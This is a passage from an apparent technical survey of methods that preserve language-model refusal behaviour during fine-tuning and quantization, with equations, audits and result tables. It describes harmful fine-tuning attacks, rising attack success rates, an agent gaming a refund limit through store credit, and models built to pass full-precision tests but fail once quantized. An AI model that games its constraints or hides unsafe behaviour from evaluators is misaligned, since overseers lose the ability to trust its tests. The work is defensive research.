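The optimizer therefore enforces a very strict average limit, in which improvements on some prompts can't offset damage to others. With 200 prompts, the rises may add up to at most 1. Four prompts that each rise by 5 fail this test, although they pass the limit on the share. The ramp's slope is the same for a prompt that has worsened slightly and one that has collapsed, so training doesn't prioritize repairing the worst cases. The paper also describes an exponential version, whose slope grows with the damage, but the experiments use the ramp.

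Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the new task. The method checks whether this direction $d$ satisfies

$$\nabla g \cdot d \le -\kappa g.$$

At the limit, where $g = 0$, this means that $g$ must not rise. Below the limit $g$ may rise, but more slowly the closer it gets. If the ordinary direction passes, training uses it. If it fails, the method subtracts just enough of $\nabla g$ to turn the condition into an equality:

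$$d = -\nabla\mathcal{L} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

For example, if a model with two weights is exactly at the limit, the task's update direction is $(3, 1)$, and $\nabla g$ is $(1, 0)$, then $\lambda = 3$ and the corrected direction is $(0, 1)$. The first weight does not change, because raising it would put the model over the limit, and the second changes as it would without the constraint. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate, so that a model over the limit should return to it in about one step.

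The proof that a model starting within the limit never leaves it requires exact values of $g$ and its gradient. In practice, each step estimates them from a *minibatch* of ten safety examples out of 5,000. A single bad prompt in a batch is 10%, twice the permitted share. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that this noise can cause violations and suggest enforcing a slightly stricter limit. That makes violations less likely but doesn't restore the exact guarantee.

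The experiments used two Qwen-3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was first trained on the 5,000 safe examples to produce the reference model, then trained for 20 passes on one of three tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or grade-school math). Harmful examples made up half the data for this second stage. A classifier then checked replies to 700 harmful prompts not used in training. In the table below, each cell for the math task gives the share of replies flagged as harmful and then the share of math problems solved.

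| Method | What it does | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | No task training | 35% / 17% | 55% / 25% | 79% / 18% |
| Plain fine-tuning | No defense | 64% / 63% | 68% / 30% | 89% / 36% |
| Vaccine | Disturbs internal activity during safety training, to harden the model | 70% / 38% | 69% / 23% | 84% / 14% |
| Booster | Simulates harmful training steps during safety training | 72% / 43% | 62% / 60% | 91% / 34% |
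| Lisa | Alternates between task and safety training | 53% / 29% | 62% / 52% | 85% / 43% |
| SafeGrad | Resolves conflicts between task and safety gradients | 50% / 54% | 61% / 32% | 82% / 36% |
| AsFT | Penalizes movement away from an "alignment direction" | 35% / 14% | 53% / 24% | 80% / 21% |
| SaLoRA | Removes a "safety direction" from each gradient | 66% / 66% | 71% / 26% | 90% / 33% |
| SafeLoRA | Corrects the weights after training | 36% / 14% | 50% / 26% | 78% / 17% |
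| Chance constraint | Corrects each step to respect the limit | 36% / 27% | 55% / 33% | 79% / 27% |

The chance constraint kept harm close to the reference level on all three models, though SafeLoRA had fewer flagged replies on all three tasks with the 9-billion-weight Qwen model. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be compared by how much they learned while keeping harm at the reference level, and by that standard theirs did best. On the 4-billion-weight model, it learned about twice as much math as AsFT or SafeLoRA, but less than half as much as plain fine-tuning. The loss was much smaller on sentiment, where it reached 96% accuracy against 97% for plain fine-tuning, and 34% of its replies were flagged against 55%.

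The result is of limited value because the reference models were themselves unsafe. As the first row of the table shows, they gave flagged replies to between 35% and 79% of harmful prompts, and the initial safety training had raised the rate for two of them. A constraint defined relative to a reference model preserves that model's behavior, including its unsafe replies. An absolute limit of 1% flagged replies would have rejected every model in the table.

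The method roughly doubles the time per training step. A faster version based on multipliers solved about as many task examples but produced more flagged replies on two of the three tasks.

### Updates that leave protected prompts alone

A stricter idea is to confine training to changes that have no effect on the behavior being protected. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights $W$ by a column of numbers, the input to that layer. Run the protected prompts through the model and collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

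$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. For example, if every protected input has a zero in third place, the third column of $W$ never affects them, and training can change it freely. Such updates lie in the *null space* of $K$.

Niu and colleagues compute the directions along which the protected inputs have almost no component and project every gradient onto them. Real inputs have at least a small component along almost every direction, so the method needs a cutoff for what counts as negligible, and the protection is approximate.

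The method protects general abilities from safety training, which is the reverse of the retailer's problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on grade-school math stayed at about 82%. Llama3-8B also became safer but lost about three points on a test of instruction following.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, confined task training to the null space of inputs collected from harmful prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful replies from 2.4% to 56%, while their method held it at 3.6% with slightly better math performance. Without the null-space projection the share was 52%, so the projection accounts for nearly all of the reduction. They got similar results on Qwen and Gemma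 models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The method assumes that new harmful prompts produce inputs like the ones in $K$. It also protects how the model processes the prompt better than how it generates the reply. If the model processes a protected prompt exactly as before, the probabilities for the first word of the reply stay the same, but each further word creates new inputs that $K$ may not contain.

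In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt all of these methods. They looked for directions that affect only safety in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, and found none. When they removed the parts of an update that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training, both harmfulness and math ability fell. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping internal activity.

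This is most serious for methods that need a separate "safety direction". Zhang and colleagues' method assumes less, because it freezes whatever the model does on harmful prompts, whether or not the same directions also serve other purposes. Any overlap should then limit what the model can still learn. The limit was small on sentiment, news topics and math, but those are narrow tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a freeze, discouraging changes to internal activity along directions tied to refusals. That leaves more room to learn, but the optimizer can again trade safety for task performance.

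### Regions of weight space with a proof

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) sets an interval of permitted values for each weight and proves in advance that every model within those intervals meets a safety limit. After any update, a program moves each weight that has left its interval to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if someone chose the data maliciously.

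The program finds a provable worst case for every model in the box by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The next layer takes that interval as its input, and so on to the end of the network. A box that contains only the current weights is always safe but permits no learning, so the method uses a multiplier, as above, to make the box as large as the limit allows. Larger boxes weren't always more useful, because the ones that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search, and later growth mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered.

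The intervals become looser with every layer, because each is calculated from the worst case of the layer before. In a deep network, the early layers can become effectively frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small image network with two convolutional layers, on the last layer of a larger image network, and on single-layer classifiers that detect hate speech or sentiment from the numerical output of a language model. The language models stayed fixed, so nobody has yet shown this kind of proof for the weights that produce a chatbot's refusals.

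### Anchoring the circuit behind refusals

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the average refusal probability can change if a small "safety circuit" stays stable. Their bound applies to much larger networks but is less well supported. They identified the circuit by running 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections through each model and keeping the features that contributed to refusals in all three collections. They then trained the models on problems the models had generated. After 500 steps without protection, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights refused 70% of harmful requests, down from 99%. With the circuit anchored, refusals stayed above 95%, and the models gained about as much ability as they did without the anchor. The largest model, Gemma-2-9B, refused 98.5% with the anchor and 69.9% without it.

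Liu and colleagues tested whether the circuit produces refusals by switching it off. The refusal rate of a small Llama model fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features made little difference. The proof assumes that the refusal probability depends only on the circuit, which isn't safe to assume when about half the refusals survived without it. It also isn't safe to assume, as the proof does, that this dependence stays the same after training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and the word position at which researchers find the direction tied to refusing.

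Another gap between the theorem and the algorithm is that the theorem assumes the circuit moves by at most $\epsilon$, while training applies a fixed-weight penalty on movement and doesn't enforce that limit. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by trial, with encouraging experimental results. In a small Llama model, a weight of 0.5 gave about 90% refusals, and higher weights gave more refusals but also more over-refusal.

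### Limits that hold with stated confidence

All the methods so far need access to the model's weights, and most need gradients. A deployer tuning a prompt or a scaffold often has neither, but can still count failures on conversations that the optimizer never saw. That count can be used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level.

Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed *Seldonian algorithms* on this principle in 2019. The user sets a limit on a measure of undesirable behavior and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, say 5%. The algorithm splits its data in two, using the first part to find a promising candidate and the second to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's true value for that measure. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the candidate.

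The choice of bound matters a great deal. One general formula, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for their own guarantees, requires the measured rate to be below the limit by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of test cases and $\beta$ is the permitted chance of error. With the retailer's 2,000 conversations and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. That is more than the entire 1% limit, so even a perfect test would fail. A violation is a yes-or-no event, though, and for those an exact binomial calculation is far less wasteful. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 2,000 conversations would show 12 or fewer violations less than 5% of the time. The retailer can therefore accept an agent with up to 12, and the original agent, with ten, passes.

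This works for one candidate, but if a compiler submits 20 prompts that all have a true rate just above 1%, and their results are independent, at least one will pass by luck more than half the time. *Learn then Test*, published by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2021, treats "this setting exceeds the limit" as a separate hypothesis for each setting and corrects for the number of hypotheses. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which lowers the maximum number of violations allowed from 12 to eight. The deployer can then have 95% confidence that all the passing settings meet the limit, and can pick the one with the highest reward.

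The confidence applies only if the test conversations are independent draws from the traffic the agent will see. Reusing the conversations also weakens it. A compiler that gets the pass-or-fail result, proposes a new prompt and tries again on the same conversations gradually fits its prompts to the test. The deployer then has to collect new conversations or plan for all the attempts in advance.

### Gaps in the data, faulty scores and empty sets

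A constraint protects only the behavior its data cover. When Zhang and colleagues used 120 harmful prompts for their projection, 24.8% of replies to new harmful prompts were harmful. With more than 220 prompts, the share was between 4% and 6%. A few hundred examples can thus keep the share of harmful replies low, at least when the new prompts resemble the old ones. Entesari and Fazlyab drew their training and test prompts from the same collection, so their results provide little evidence about prompts in another language or new jailbreaks.

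Collecting more data helps up to a point, but the more of a model's behavior is protected, the less training can change it, and protecting everything would stop the model from changing at all. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of protected samples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general abilities but learned less from the safety training.

A faulty safety score is harder to deal with, because the optimizer searches for high reward and violations the score misses carry no penalty. For example, an agent that gets around a limit on cash refunds by giving out store credit still fully satisfies the constraint. The score that Entesari and Fazlyab use also has a gap, because it does not measure the text the model itself generates. In a run with only 5% harmful examples, the smaller Qwen model gave flagged replies to 38.6% of harmful prompts after constrained training on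 math, compared with 35.0% for its reference.

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own replies with a learned judge instead. This brings the score closer to real behavior, but the optimizer can exploit the judge's errors. Evaluating with a second judge that is kept out of training partly addresses this. Niu and colleagues trained with scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and evaluated mostly with GPT-4, whose scores also showed large safety gains. Such agreement is good evidence that the model didn't just learn the first judge's quirks, although two judges can make the same mistakes. For rules about money or data access, it's better to enforce the limit with ordinary code that the optimizer can't change.

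Finally, there may be no feasible candidate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this can't happen if the starting model meets the limit and the optimizer may return it unchanged. That applies to fine-tuning and most prompt changes, but not to steps that must produce something different, such as a student a tenth the size or a model that fits into 4 gigabytes. In those cases, it may be impossible to meet both the limit on violations and the limit on over-refusal. In the multiplier method, $\lambda$ keeps growing when no candidate is feasible. A penalty gives no such warning, since some candidate always has the highest score. The retailer would then have to keep the larger model, pay for more memory, or ask the reviewer to accept a weaker limit.

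## Quantization: rounding the weights

When the hosting company stores the retailer's model at 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 at 16 bits. Rounding to these values changes nearly every weight slightly.

### A scale and a rounding

Quantization software splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and spaces 16 permitted values evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding of a weight $w$ as

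$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - z}{s}\right) + z.$$

The *scale* $s$ is the gap between neighboring values, and $z$ is an offset, here the lowest weight in the group. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the range is 0.75. Sixteen values have 15 gaps between them, so $s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05$.

| Original weight | Steps above −0.30 | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
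|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 3.8 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.17 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

No rounding error can exceed half a gap, or 0.025. But if the largest weight were 2.70, the gap would grow to 0.2, and a weight of 0.02 would round to 0.10. Smaller groups limit this kind of damage, but the model has to store a scale and offset for each group. With groups of 64, these add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

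### Choosing the rounding with calibration data

Rounding each weight to the nearest value doesn't always give the best output. Suppose the weights 0.02 and 0.17 both receive an input of 1. The exact output is 0.19, and nearest rounding gives 0.15. Rounding 0.17 up to 0.20 makes that weight less accurate, but the output becomes 0.20, which is much closer.

To use this, the software needs typical inputs, which it gets by running *calibration data*, usually a small sample of ordinary text, through the original model. Two common methods are GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to cancel the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply large inputs, scales them up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match. In the example, doubling 0.02 gives 0.04, which rounds to 0.05. Because the input is halved, the rounded weight has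 the effect of 0.025, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

Both methods try to keep down the *reconstruction error*,

$$E = \|WX - Q(W)X\|^2,$$

where $X$ holds the calibration inputs. Engineers then usually check *perplexity*, which rises when the model gives lower probability to the words of a reference text. (It is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token.) Neither formula has a safety term. Wee and colleagues calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, in which a refusal would be a rare sight.

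Averaging over tokens can also hide a change in refusals, because whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply. If one token in 10,000 of the reference text were such a word, and the log-probability of each fell by 5, the average would fall by 0.0005 and perplexity would rise by 0.05%.

Wee and colleagues compared four objectives in the same quantizer on Llama-3.1-8B. The objective with the lowest reconstruction error also had the lowest safety score, 57.2, although two others scored within a point of it. The safety score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety, so it measures knowledge of safety more than refusal behavior.

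### Audits that disagree

In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), every quantization method tested weakened safety. With the same sampling settings before and after quantization, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 25.1% to 42.4% in the worst of six cases and from 25.8% to 30.3% in the mildest. On Gemma-7B-Instruct it rose by about 6 to 8 points. The most striking comparison, a rise from 0.3% to 42.4% on the Llama model after 4-bit AWQ, uses different sampling settings for the two figures.

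The 8-bit AWQ copy of the Llama model was almost as bad, at 39.1% in the worst case. This is odd because 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller than 4-bit ones, and it conflicts with other audits. Kadadekar tested one 8-bit format and found that no build in it changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.6 points.

Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested also train the model during quantization. With ten harmless training examples, one of these, QLoRA, produced attack success rates of 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. The similarity of these rates suggests that the training, rather than the rounding, did most of the damage. With ten harmful examples, the three methods that include training produced rates of 71% to 85% at 4 bits.

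Kadadekar found that seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less despite stable text quality. No build in Q4_K_M did, although that format is also 4-bit and is common among people who run models on their own computers. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 8.5 points higher on text quality than the original but refused 68 points less often.

Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure, and all 36 pairs were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. An engineer therefore can't learn from one model how much quality loss signals a safety problem and apply that rule to another. A check on how refusals are worded did better, flagging all ten risky builds (one was borderline) and clearing 23 of 45, but Kadadekar set its cutoff using those same builds.

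The language of the test also matters. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested five quantization methods on three models. The table gives the share of safe replies to harmful requests before and after 4-bit GPTQ.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
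| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |

Testing the Qwen model only in English would have revealed no problem. The judge had a separate label for nonsensical replies, so part of the decline in Korean and Arabic may come from garbled replies rather than harmful advice.

Garbled text can badly distort an audit. After quantization with SmoothQuant, the Gemma model produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet automated classifiers scored its attack success rate at 100% on two English benchmarks. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded the SmoothQuant version of Gemma from their later analysis.

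Agnihotri, Xu and Vath ran into the same problem in *Jagged Robustness*. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights fulfilled 56.7% of unsafe requests at full precision and 77.6% at 4 bits, but the share of highly repetitive replies rose from 3% to 42%. The 4-billion-weight version stayed coherent at 4 bits, and its score for following ordinary instructions dropped by only one point, but it went along with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%. It also fulfilled 57 of 300 plainly unsafe requests, up from 44, though with AWQ the number fell to 33.

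### Tracing the shifts to the rounding error

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya examined why quantization makes some models refuse less and others more. Kaya gave three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, the same prompts before and after quantization. Each model always picked its most likely token, so rerunning the unquantized model reproduced its text exactly.

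Kaya began with 8-bit copies, whose next-token predictions barely differ from the originals'. On a stress test of 562 harmful requests, only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals' word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts for the three models. But the rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Many replies were close to the line between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance can change an early word and that word can determine whether the rest of the reply complies or refuses.

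Churn of up to 10% can therefore come from a change with no effect on the overall rate. This makes it harder to interpret the results of *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), which tested 50 quantized models for bias. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the aggregate score stayed the same, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Hua and colleagues call the flips invisible harms. They may be right if the new stereotypes fall mostly on one group, but flips that cancel out could also be chance changes in responses that were nearly evenly split between biased and unbiased.

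At 4 bits, churn was 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%, and two of Kaya's models also shifted in one direction. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the stress-test prompts, up from 18.0%. Of the 101 prompts whose label changed, 68 moved toward harm and 33 away from it, a split that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build produced which reply. The shift estimated from these labels was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33).

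Llama-3.2-3B didn't shift on the stress test. On 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, however, its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% for the original model. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it wasn't simply safer. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts.

The third model, Qwen3-4B, had no significant shift in either setting. Its 4-bit copy complied ten points more often than the original on a preliminary set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new prompts. An auditor who stopped after the first 200 prompts would have reported a serious loss of safety.

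Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the models in the same way. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the quantized weights are $W + E$. One test used the mirror image, $W - E$, which reverses every error. In the worked example, rounding turned 0.02 into 0.00, so the mirror image would turn it into 0.04. Other copies shuffled the errors among the weights in each group or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows the change from the original in percentage points.

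| Copy of the model | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies on the stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors hardly moved the models, though they should have moved them in the same direction as the real error if each model simply had a characteristic reaction to noise. The shifts also grew steadily with the size of the real error, which suggests that the specific pattern of rounding caused them. The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose six shuffled or random copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Neither mirror image differed significantly from the original, but each clearly differed from the real 4-bit copy.

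The half-error copy of Llama shows that a quality check can miss a change in safety behavior. Its average log-probability on harmless text fell by 0.005 per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%. Few engineers would worry about a rise that small, but the copy's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

These results explain much of the disagreement between audits. Rounding error depends on the format, group size and calibration text, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, in line with Kadadekar's results. A 4-bit floating-point format did not change Qwen2.5-3B's rate but cut Llama's compliance by 16 points.

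None of Kaya's measurements predicted which builds would shift. The models were small and each gave one short reply per prompt, so the exact numbers won't carry over to larger systems. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each build with its original.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports tests of several open models at different levels of compression. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions. But about a quarter of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes, in all eight languages tested. One prompt asked about tenants two months behind on rent, some students and some middle-aged, without asking for a generalization about either group.

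The share of stereotyped answers stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels, so compression can't be the source of most of them. In the underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (2026), two language models judged the answers, and their results diverged when compression broke the model's text. Ferrara acknowledges that whether stereotyped answers increase with compression depends on the judge. Both judges also overstated how often answers rebutted a stereotype, so the paper reports every result as a difference between scores from the same judge. The one-in-four figure is an absolute level from a single judge, so it is less certain than these comparisons.

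*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found mixed effects. Quantization could make a model less toxic, but it tended to slightly increase stereotypes in generated text, especially under heavy compression. On this evidence, a test suite that covers only refusals and multiple-choice questions can miss a bias problem, whether or not quantization caused it. The retailer would also need open-ended questions about its customers, in every language those customers use.

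### The tested build and the shipped build

Ferrara argues that an evaluation of the full-precision model doesn't cover a compressed build, and that each evaluation should name the deployed configuration. A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough. Kaya's 4-bit formats used between 4.25 and 5 bits per weight, and formats of the same size behaved differently. In the cases Ferrara examined, precision labels understated the real compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

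The retailer's reviewer should therefore record the quantization method, group size, calibration data, software version, and a checksum that identifies the exact file. Testing the shipped file also matters for security, because someone can build a model to pass its tests at full precision but fail them once quantized.

### A contrastive loss in the quantizer

Wee and colleagues put a safety term into the quantizer's own objective. Refusals come mostly from post-training, so the difference between a pretrained model and its post-trained version should contain the safety behavior. The method has four steps:

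1. Insert a matrix $T$ and its inverse into each layer. Because $WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$, the output stays the same until the software rounds, and a good choice of $T$ makes the weights and inputs easier to round.
2. For each calibration text, compute the next-token probabilities of the pretrained model ($p_{\text{PT}}$), the post-trained model ($p_{\text{FT}}$) and the quantized model ($p_Q$).
3. Adjust $T$ to pull $p_Q$ toward $p_{\text{FT}}$ on the 500 tokens that the post-trained model finds most likely, and to push it away from $p_{\text{PT}}$ on the 500 tokens where the other two models differ most.
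4. Merge $T$ into the weights and round them with GPTQ.

The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}$, so this is a penalty with a fixed weight $\alpha$. If both terms covered the whole vocabulary, it would equal, up to a constant,

$$-\sum_y \big(p_{\text{FT}}(y) - \alpha\, p_{\text{PT}}(y)\big)\log p_Q(y).$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a harmful request, a word that opens a refusal might have probability 0.9 after post-training and 0.1 before it. The bracket is then 0.825, so raising $p_Q$ lowers the loss. If a word that opens a compliant reply has probability 0.02 after and 0.4 before, the bracket is −0.28, so lowering $p_Q$ lowers the loss. In this second case the loss can fall without limit, because the logarithm does so as $p_Q$ approaches zero. With the whole vocabulary and $\alpha = 1$, perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8 to 69,000. The restriction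 to 500 tokens kept it at 8.4.

With 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 60.1, compared with 57.5 for the best existing method and 62.6 for the original model. On Qwen2-7B the gain was only 0.3 points. The Llama score also varied irregularly with the weight $\alpha$. It was 58.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1, which suggests that part of the best result is luck. The push affects everything that post-training changed, including tone and formatting as well as refusals.

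### Patching the quantized model

Wee and colleagues change the rounding itself, while Chen and colleagues repair a model that someone has already quantized. Their method, Q-resafe, runs a set of prompts through the original and the quantized model. It labels the original's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as the worse one, then trains on the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{Q}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{Q}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

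Here $\pi_{Q^0}$ is the quantized model before the repair, $\pi_Q$ is the model under repair, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the original model's reply and less likely to give its own earlier reply.

Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem most important for safety, to protect the model's other abilities. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, ignoring the sign, and reselects the highest-scoring weights every 1,000 steps. It rounds the changes to the model's low precision as it applies them.

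On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% when it updated the top 60% of the weights. Updating only the top 20% reduced it to 13.9%. When the ten training examples were harmful, the repaired model's rate was still about 13 points above the original's. The repair also always labels the original's reply as the better one, so if the original complied with a harmful request and the quantized copy refused it, the repair trains the copy to comply.

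### Realigning a fine-tuned model

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues use quantization to undo safety damage from earlier fine-tuning. They train a simple classifier for each layer of the original model, which learns to separate the layer's activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones. The quantizer then gets a different goal for each type of prompt. On harmless prompts it minimizes reconstruction error. On harmful ones it minimizes

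$$\lambda\log\big(1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{h}} + b)}\big),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the layer's activity after quantization and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ define the classifier's boundary. This term shrinks as the activity moves deeper into the harmful side. It is another penalty, with weight $\lambda$, and the quantizer can adjust only its scaling and clipping settings to reduce it.

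Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset with 10% harmful examples, after which 44.2% of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful. Their quantizer reduced this to 8.7%, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by half a point. The main experiments used 8 bits, where rounding alone does little harm, so they don't show that the method would repair the damage from a bad 4-bit rounding. General-knowledge accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests. Cao and colleagues' models still distinguished harmful requests internally while complying with them, which is a reason to check replies as well as the internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

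### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues leave the most safety-relevant weights unrounded. For each weight $\theta$ they calculate

$$\text{SafeScore}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),$$

where each $I$ is the average squared gradient with respect to that weight, on safety data or on ordinary instructions. A high score means that changing the weight affects safety more than general ability. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. This is neither a penalty nor a limit on behavior. It restricts which weights may change and relies on the scores to have found the right ones.

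Memory use is high, at an average of $0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2$ bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 11 gigabytes. An ordinary 8-bit copy takes about 8 gigabytes, and in the same study two 8-bit formats stayed closest to the original models.

The results are also hard to interpret. With protection, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 9.6% under plain AWQ and 15.2% for the original model. Leaving weights unchanged could explain a return to 15.2%, but not a rate four times as high. Rounding the other 40% of the weights may have pushed the model toward refusing, as it did with Kaya's Llama. Testing the protected model on harmless requests in Korean would show whether it now refuses too much.

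Chen and colleagues also tried keeping critical weights at 16 bits, without training. Across their six sampling settings, the Llama model's attack success rate stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's, which is a more believable result for a method meant to preserve behavior.

| Repair | Kind | What it needs | Cost for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | Penalty during quantization | The pretrained model; ordinary text | 26 minutes on one A100 processor instead of 22 |
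| Q-resafe | Later repair by training | The original model; prompts | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Q-realign | Penalty during quantization | The original model; harmful prompts | 1.4 GPU-hours |
| Critical weights at 16 bits | Exemption from rounding | Safety and fairness data | About 11 gigabytes of memory instead of 4 |

None of these repairs requires measured safety to stay within a limit, so none is a threshold constraint. The hosting company can add one by building the model in several formats, testing each build against the original, and discarding any that exceed the limit. Building and testing take little enough computation to make this practical, at least with small models. Kaya's logged experiments, with dozens of builds of three models, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

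## Distillation: training a smaller model on a larger one

Distillation produces new weights instead of rounding existing ones, as quantization does. The retailer's supplier trained a small model, the student, on the outputs of the approved model, the teacher. The student in such a project is often a finished chat model that already refuses harmful requests. It may not learn the teacher's refusals, and the training may also erase its own.

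### Matching probabilities and copying answers

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, the loss at that position is the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

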